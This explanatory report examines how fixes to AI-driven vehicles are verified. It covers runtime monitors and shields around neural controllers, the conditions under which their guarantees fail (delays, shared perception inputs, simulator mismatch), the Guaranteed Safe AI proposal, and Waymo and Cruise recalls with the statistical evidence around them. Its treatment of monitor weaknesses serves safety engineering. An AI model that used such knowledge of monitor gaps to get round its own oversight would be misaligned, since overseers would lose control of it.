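Prebet and colleagues built such an envelope for the highway network that crashed in 99.6% of runs once the cars ahead braked more often. The envelope covers two cars in one lane. It assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as physically possible at any moment, that the controlled car's brakes deliver at least a stated minimum, and that the controller decides again within a stated time. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each of the two main safety proofs in under 20 seconds.

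With the numbers from the braking example and a stationary obstacle, their formula requires these distances. The half second is now the longest wait until the next decision, and each action takes effect immediately.

| Action at 20 m/s | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 61.25 m |
| Hold speed | 50 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40 m |

Between 40 and 50 metres, braking is the only permitted action. If the obstacle is instead a car also moving at 20 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so all three distances fall by 25 metres.

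The researchers used the formula in two ways. Their monitor brakes whenever the network chooses an action that isn't permitted. Their shield removes the actions that aren't permitted, then takes the remaining action that the network scores highest. The table gives the average driving score and the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a crash.

| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
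|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Cars ahead brake | 5.44, 99.6% crashed | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

In the original traffic, the network had no crashes even without the monitor, and adding the monitor lowered its score by about 5%. The shield caused no such drop. In the braking traffic, the network almost always crashed on its own, but adding either the monitor or the shield prevented every crash without retraining.

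However, the simulator didn't match the model used in the proof. The exercise's organisers had supplied both a written specification and a simulator, and Prebet and colleagues proved their envelope for the specification. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" command only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 speeds up when the network outputs "brake". The researchers had to change this setting and train a new network before the proof could apply.

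The researchers found other differences between the simulator and the specification. The simulated car always braked at full power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes. It also sometimes reached speeds outside the permitted range, which would have turned off the shield if the researchers hadn't loosened its limits. They treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but they note that in other projects the simulator could be right and the specification wrong.

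### What survives a fix

The proof behind a monitor covers every action that any controller could propose, so it doesn't depend on the network's weights and still holds after a developer fine-tunes or replaces the network. A VerSAILLE proof covers the network itself, so the developer has to run the verifier again after either change.

The monitor's guarantee covers only the property that someone proved. If the monitor enforces a minimum following distance and a fix makes the car drift out of its lane, the monitor won't intervene. A bad fix can also make the car brake more often, because the monitor replaces proposals that would have led to crashes.

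A fix can also break the guarantee without changing the monitor's code. Sha lists three properties that need proof: faults in the untrusted software can't corrupt the trusted parts, the trusted parts run on time, and the backup works despite the faults the design allows for. Suppose the fixed network is larger and shares a computer with the monitor, delaying the monitor's response by 0.2 seconds. At 20 m/s the car travels 4 metres in that time, so a switch at 50 metres comes too late.

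Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can also stop the original backup from working, because they can change how a machine responds. If worn brakes slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 60 metres to stop, so switching to the backup at 50 metres ends in a collision at about 9 m/s.

### What the monitor can perceive

The monitor in the braking example needs the clear distance as an input. If the driving network supplies it, the monitor's calculation will also leave out any pedestrian the network fails to detect.

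*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design that gives the monitor its own obstacle detector. The detector applies conventional geometry to measurements from lidar, a laser sensor. It is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

This guarantee sets a speed limit. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away, so the car in the braking example can safely drive at 20 m/s. It might not find an obstacle 0.5 metres high until the car is 30 metres away, which lowers the limit to 15 m/s.

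The guarantee assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away. Bansal and colleagues call road users who cross the vehicle's path an open problem, so a monitor of this kind would not have guaranteed the safety of the pedestrian in San Francisco.

The earlier design also brakes for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. To reduce this braking, Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the driving network's lane detection. The car then brakes fully only for obstacles in its own lane and just releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes. They prove that the car remains protected against missed obstacles as long as the lane detection is correct. If obstacle detection and lane detection fail together, the car is less protected than under the earlier design.

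In their main test system, one end-to-end driving network detects both lanes and obstacles. Fine-tuning it to correct obstacle detection could also change its lane detection, which the monitor uses as an input. The guarantee would then depend on the fix not having damaged lane detection, even though the monitor was supposed to make such side effects harmless.

### Backups and the cost of caution

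Some machines have no obvious backup action. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the 777's backup has to be able to fly it. A car can usually stop in its lane, but stopping isn't always safe. In Prebet and colleagues' model, the backup brakes if the other car is ahead and accelerates if it is behind. The proof covers one other car at a time, and with cars close both ahead and behind, the backup would have to brake and accelerate at once.

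The size of the backup's proved region limits the untrusted controller's freedom, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. For mobile robots, they switch between several backups, which enlarges the region in which the untrusted controller may act.

Some interventions happen only because the proof doesn't cover every safe situation. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these by extending the proof while the machine runs. When an action would take the machine outside the region already proved safe, their program tries to prove that the backup could recover from there too. They tested this on a simulated racing car whose backup steers to the middle of the track and stops. Over 7.5 laps and 15,000 decisions, the program extended the region 2,945 times, and the backup had to act only 123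 times. Each extension took less than a second on a desktop computer, but that is still slow for a racing car, so they suggest that real systems could switch to the backup first and complete the proof later.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that a shield gives no guarantee of correctness if it uses an unverified barrier function.

Many traffic rules don't concern distance. A car that drives past a stopped school bus can keep well clear of everything around it, so a distance monitor would allow it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. For school buses, the monitor would have to recognise the bus and its signals, but the lidar detector only detects obstacles and does not identify them. Recognising the bus would require a neural network, and nobody has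 a formal description of a school bus to verify the network against.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to general AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model includes probabilities, the proof can give an upper limit on the chance of harm.

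The highway study has the same components on a small scale: equations for two cars, a minimum gap, and a theorem prover. The world model for an AI that designs medicines would have to cover human biology, and the one for an AI that manages a power grid would have to cover the grid and everyone who uses it. AI could help write both the models and the proofs, but a proof checker cannot verify that a model matches the world.

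Critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models, not to the physical world, and that the threats people most want to rule out involve systems too complex to model accurately. The highway study supports this objection, because its specification and simulator gave the brake command different effects even though both described the same simple exercise.

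Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious enough. Prebet and colleagues' proof allows the car ahead any acceleration within its physical limits, so it doesn't need to predict what that car will do. A monitor can also check whether the surroundings behave as the model allows. But when the researchers tried such a check, the simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive in most states, and they had to relax the check. Caution also limits what a system can do, as with the car that would have to crawl past every pavement.

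These answers seem strong enough for narrow tasks with known physics and a reliable backup, but not for general AI. Work published in late 2026 deals with tasks close to these. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering and operations in which a rules engine stands between AI agents and trusted tools, such as a validated solver or an algorithm that keeps aircraft apart. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a research agenda for physical machines that use large general-purpose models. A verified controller would take over whenever a monitor could not justify leaving the learned controller in charge.

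Both designs need a trusted fallback for the task. An AI agent that manages a company's computers may not have one, because stopping halfway through moving a database can itself do damage. The monitor would also need a formula for harm, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful emails from harmless ones.

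## Releasing the fix and checking it in service

When a fixed system goes back into service, people outside the company can see whether the failure returns. In a well-documented recent case, Waymo's robotaxis kept driving past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The law requires drivers to wait for these buses because children may be crossing.

### How an update made the cars pass school buses

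Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the interaction between the two sometimes caused a car waiting at a stopped school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off while the stop arm was still out. Testing the new predictions on their own could easily have missed this failure, because it also required the older feature.

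Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus but drove on too early, the first event Waymo has traced to this cause. The same day, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and along its other side, close to children getting off. The regulator NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening note, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

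In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in steps between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The filing gives no details of the validation, so it is unclear whether Waymo replayed a few recorded incidents, varied them thousands of times or tested the software on real roads.

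The hotfix gives waiting for a school bus priority over getting out of its way. The same release included other changes to how the cars behave around stopped school buses. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

### What happened after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and it will also look for the cause of the later incidents.

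"Most" refers to a count, but judging the fix requires a rate. The defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and nearly a year passed between the end of the rollout and the query. Suppose NHTSA had identified 30 incidents in those nine weeks and 40 in the next 50. Most would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 3.3 a week to 0.8. If the same 40 had all happened by the end of January 2026, the rate would have risen slightly, to 3.7. The real numbers are confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

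The best measure is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. A weekly rate is less suitable because Waymo's fleet grew during 2026, and more cars meet more buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA told Waymo to supply the missing number of encounters for each car and the software version running in each incident.

In Austin, Texas, the school district's bus cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025, or about 1.5 a week, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, so there were five more in two months. If holidays took up about three weeks of those two months, the old pace would have produced about nine violations.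 At that pace, chance alone would give five or fewer about 12% of the time, so these figures suggest an improvement but don't confirm one.

The district also complained about five incidents that happened after Waymo told it, in a letter of 5 November, that the updates "were in place" (quoted in Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*). These five are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear, because they are among the 19 recorded by 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the hotfix. Some or all of the cars may have been running the old software. The incidents do show that Waymo was too early in describing the problem as solved.

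An incident on 1 December is harder to explain this way. A district official quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* took it as proof that the changes had not resolved the issue. It proves that cars with the fix could still pass a stopped bus, but the cause may have been different from before.

At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't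 regulate. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The hotfix may have worked as intended that morning, since the car stopped and waited. But the closed loop included a person, and a replay would have passed if it had left out the question or supplied the right answer to it.

Some violations before the fix may also have had other causes. Waymo attributed only 12 traffic citations to the August release, fewer than the 19 violations that Austin alone had recorded by the same date. Some violations may not have led to a citation, or the two organisations may have counted differently. But if some of the 19 had another cause, the hotfix could not have prevented further violations from that cause.

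Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the issue. That is right if the issue is that the cars pass stopped school buses, which is what matters for children's safety. If the issue is the interaction between the new predictions and the older feature, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can yet tell whether the recall fixed it. Waymo could have a sound replay claim, and even a sound family claim, about that interaction while its cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

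The most recent evidence favours Waymo. In November 2026 the company told reporters that it had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB had added a 25 March incident to its investigation. Excluding the summer holidays, roughly 20 school weeks passed between then and November, enough for about 30 violations at Austin's original rate. If the cameras kept running and the cars kept driving at school times, zero violations would be far too few to be luck.

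However, citations can miss incidents, including the one on 22 September 2025 that Waymo found through its own monitoring. The improvement also came months after the hotfix, so later software or better answers from remote workers may have caused it.

### Cruise's two recalls

Cruise made stronger claims than Waymo in both of its 2023 recalls. After one of its cars hit the back of an articulated bus, Cruise told NHTSA it had determined that the issue "would not recur" once the update was installed. After the October crash in San Francisco, Cruise said a car with the update would have stayed where it was.

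The bus crash resembles Waymo's case in one respect. A software release on 12 January 2023 introduced the fault, which affected predictions of how another vehicle would move. The crash happened 70 days later. The updated software was then on the road for about seven months before Cruise stopped its driverless cars on 26 October.

If no similar crash happened in those seven months, that would be little evidence that the fix worked, because one crash is too few to estimate how often the old software would have caused them. Even a fault that causes one crash every 3.7 years on average has a 5% chance of causing one in its first 70 days. At that rate, the old software would have had an 85% chance of getting through the next seven months without another. The fleet also grew, from 300 cars at the time of the crash to 950 by the autumn, which would lower that chance. But even with 950 cars throughout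 the seven months, it would still have been 61%.

There is even less evidence about the October fix. Cruise installed it in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service, but the company closed down first. The fault had been in the software for two years. By the 3/n rule, checking that the new version does better than Cruise's estimate for the old one would take 30 to 300 million miles without such an event. Waymo's whole fleet, at its 2025 rate of two million miles a week, would need between 15 weeks and almost three years to drive that far.

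So neither statement has been refuted, and service experience couldn't have confirmed either in the time available. Waymo's fix is easier to judge because its cars meet stopped school buses every school day and the buses carry cameras.

### Restricting where the cars drive

In 2026 Waymo filed several recalls before it had a final software fix, and in the meantime limited where and when its cars could drive. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars off faster roads at places and times with a higher risk of flooding. The decision to release the school bus hotfix had come more than five weeks after the first known event.

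In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. The incidents happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo again had no final fix, so it restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

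In an amended filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The school bus fault also involved priorities, because the software ranked getting out of the way above waiting. A driving system has to rank many such goals, and correcting the order of two of them in one situation does not change how it ranks the other pairs.

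Waymo's cars were driving on freeways again by October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they had eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California called the company's driverless cars an imminent hazard and barred them from its freeways, and Waymo ended freeway trips nationwide. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. On the same day, it issued a second recall of the whole fleet because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had fixed that fault in software before it filed the recall.

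#### Why a restriction supports a stronger claim

A car that never drives on a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. This is a region claim, the strongest of the four kinds, and engineers can verify it without knowing how the driving network works. It requires only that the maps mark every freeway correctly and that the route planner never uses one, both of which they can check with ordinary software tests. A patch, by contrast, has to make the network or its surrounding code respond correctly to every cone, sign and flashing light that a road crew might put out.

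The restriction also leaves the driving software unchanged, so the cars' record on city streets still applies. A patch could change how they behave even on streets that never had a problem.

Some restrictions are less firm than a freeway ban. Waymo's flood restriction covers conditions with "an elevated risk", so it relies on a forecast, and a burst water main on a dry day would not trigger it. Maps can be wrong too, as in the San Francisco crash.

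Restrictions also move traffic elsewhere. Suppose that a fleet drives 20 million miles on freeways, with two incidents per million miles, and 80 million on streets, with one per million. It has 40 incidents on freeways and 80 on streets, 120 in total. If freeways are banned but passengers still make those trips, on street routes that are 30% longer, the cars drive another 26 million street miles and have 106 incidents in total. The ban then prevents 14 incidents, about a third of the 40 that happened on freeways.

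Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a restriction of this kind, to stop driving in the mornings and afternoons while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused the district's request and said its updated cars already did better than human drivers around school buses.

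If Waymo had stopped service during those hours, it would have lost some of its busiest periods, and passengers would have gone to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. But stopping would have prevented almost all the later violations in Austin, whatever their cause, including the one that began with a wrong answer from Michigan. A reasonable compromise would have been to stop only until the new software had its own track record, perhaps with Waymo's staff driving the cars past buses in the meantime.

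A restriction only postpones the need for evidence about the fix. When Waymo let its cars back onto freeways, it relied on a new claim about how they drive there, and the incidents in October and November were evidence against that claim.

### Releasing a new version in stages

A developer can learn a lot about a new version from a shadow run, in which the old version drives while the new one receives the same sensor data and computes what it would have done. Engineers then review every case where the two differ. This directly tests a targeted fix for side effects, because the two versions should differ only in situations like the one that failed. If a fix for school buses also changes what the car does at roundabouts, the developer will see it within days.

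At two million miles a week, one disagreement per 1,000 miles would produce 2,000 weekly cases, which a team can sort with some automatic help. After fine-tuning, the team would have to ignore differences too small to matter.

A shadow run, like feeding recorded images to new software, leaves out the closed loop. So the next stage has to let the new version control the car with a trained driver on board, as in Cruise's test fleet. The new version then goes into a few driverless cars, and later into larger shares of the fleet.

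The size and length of each stage limit what it can reveal. Waymo took 12 days to roll out the hotfix. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 3.4 million miles in that time, perhaps half of them with the new software. A side effect that caused an incident every 200,000 miles would almost certainly have appeared, but one that caused a crash every 10 million miles would have had about an 84% chance of going unnoticed.

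#### Stopping rules

The developer should decide before the release what result would halt it. Otherwise the engineers will judge incidents one at a time, and they can nearly always find something unusual about each one that seems to excuse it. For example, a developer might accept at most one violation in 1,000 encounters with stopped buses, and halt the rollout if the first 1,000 encounters include three or more. This rule would wrongly halt a version that just meets the target about 8% of the time, and would catch a version with five times that violation rate about 88% of the time. A single injury should be enough to halt the rollout.

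Halting a release usually means going back to the previous version. Waymo's faulty behaviour appeared only with the August release, so returning to the earlier software would have removed it, along with any improvements in that release. The previous version also had a record in service, which a hotfix lacks. This option doesn't appear in Waymo's chronology. Going back may be impractical after several months, because the maps and other components have changed too, but the first known event came only about a week after the wide deployment.

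#### What to watch for

The developer has to watch for both the old failure and its opposite. Waymo had given its cars the feature because a robotaxi that blocks a bus or an ambulance also causes harm. A fix that makes the cars wait longer could bring back that problem, and the developer would not see it in a count of school bus violations.

A staged release allows a fair comparison of versions. If the developer randomly chooses which cars get the update, both groups face the same weather, school timetable and traffic, so a difference between them too large to be chance comes from the software. Comparing the whole fleet before and after an update mixes the effect of the fix with the effects of other changes, such as holidays.

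Monitoring also needs a source of information besides the car. If a car doesn't recognise a school bus, its log may contain no sign that it passed one. Austin's bus cameras were valuable because they did not depend on Waymo's perception system. Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, developers are meant to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. A good indicator for the school bus fix would be violations per encounter, as counted by bus cameras.

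### What authorities accept as evidence

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a software fix in advance. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, remedy it free of charge, and file eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. In the recall report, the manufacturer describes the remedy and how it differs from the old component. The report has no field for test results, so the manufacturer in the school bus case was able to describe its testing with just the words "successful validation".

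NHTSA does check that a recall has a remedy. In its letter acknowledging the flood recall, it told Waymo that the required description of the remedy was still missing. NHTSA can also ask for much more once it has opened an investigation. In December 2025 it requested every test and simulation related to the school bus incidents, the criteria Waymo had used to judge safety, all relevant software changes since March 2020, and the rules by which remote workers let a car proceed. These are the right questions for judging a fix, but NHTSA asked them after the hotfix was in every car.

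European authorities get involved earlier, because a vehicle type needs approval before sale and the manufacturer must tell the approval authority about changes to the approved type. The authority then decides whether the change needs new tests. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to have a process for working out whether an update affects any approved system or any other function needed for safe driving. The rule therefore covers side effects, but the manufacturer assesses them and the authority mainly audits the process.

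The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles sets out how to judge whether a simulator is credible. The assessor considers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much skill its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. Suitability for the purpose matters most after a fix, because a simulator validated for braking distances may be useless for testing whether a car recognises flashing lights in low sun.

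Car regulators could learn from how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles changes to medical devices. Under its 2024 guidance on AI-enabled device software, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the data and tests for each, the results each must achieve, and the possible harm. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a listed change without a new application if it passes its tests. If it fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

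This forces the developer to choose the pass mark before seeing the results, which removes much of the temptation to keep adjusting the test. But the plan only covers changes that someone foresaw. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a network on images from a new scanner, but it could hardly have listed a correction for two features that would interfere with each other two years later. For such emergency fixes, a regulator could agree on which simulator to use, how many fresh cases to test, how long the shadow run should last, and which events halt the release before anyone knows the fault.

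None of these authorities demands a proof about the network. They differ mainly in how much other evidence they want before the cars return to the road.

### Comparison with human drivers

Waymo and its supporters argue that the right test is whether the cars are safer than the people they replace. This argument has merit, because society already accepts the risk from human drivers, and more people will die if a safer car is kept off the road until it is perfect. According to Axios, Waymo reports 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. Human drivers also make the same mistake that the Waymo car made on 12 January. The NTSB found that six vehicles passed the stopped school bus in that incident, and humans were driving the other five.

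Comparing the fleet with humans can also reveal a bad fix, if the fix does enough harm. Minor collisions are common enough that a large fleet would show a clear rise in them within weeks.

For rare faults, the comparison is nearly useless. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, against the American rate of about 1.09, and a faulty update adds another 0.1. With or without the fault, the fleet's death rate is less than a third of the rate for human drivers. The developer can't tell from the overall figure whether a fix worked, even though the fault increases deaths by half.

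The record also comes from earlier versions of the software. By the same rule as before, cars running one version would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it has a lower death rate than human drivers. At two million miles a week, that takes more than two and a half years, and Waymo replaces its software far more often. A comparison across many versions fairly tests the company and its methods, but it covers the next update only if that update is about as good as the earlier ones. The August 2025 release shows how an update can be worse in a way that no average would have predicted.

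Whether a car does better than human drivers depends on which drivers the developer compares it with. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The 2026 UN rules instead use a competent and careful driver as the standard, and that driver stops for a school bus every time. Waymo's updated cars could do better than human drivers around school buses, as the company claims, and still fall short of that standard. Supporting the claim also requires the number of school bus encounters for both the cars and the human drivers, which Waymo has not published.

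A driver who illegally passes a school bus makes one mistake, and a fine may prevent the next, but a mistake in a software update can be repeated by every car that receives it until the company notices and replaces the software. A good fix is valuable for the same reason, since it improves thousands of cars at once. However, a developer who releases a fix to the whole fleet based on a replay is running the real test on everyone who shares the road with those cars.
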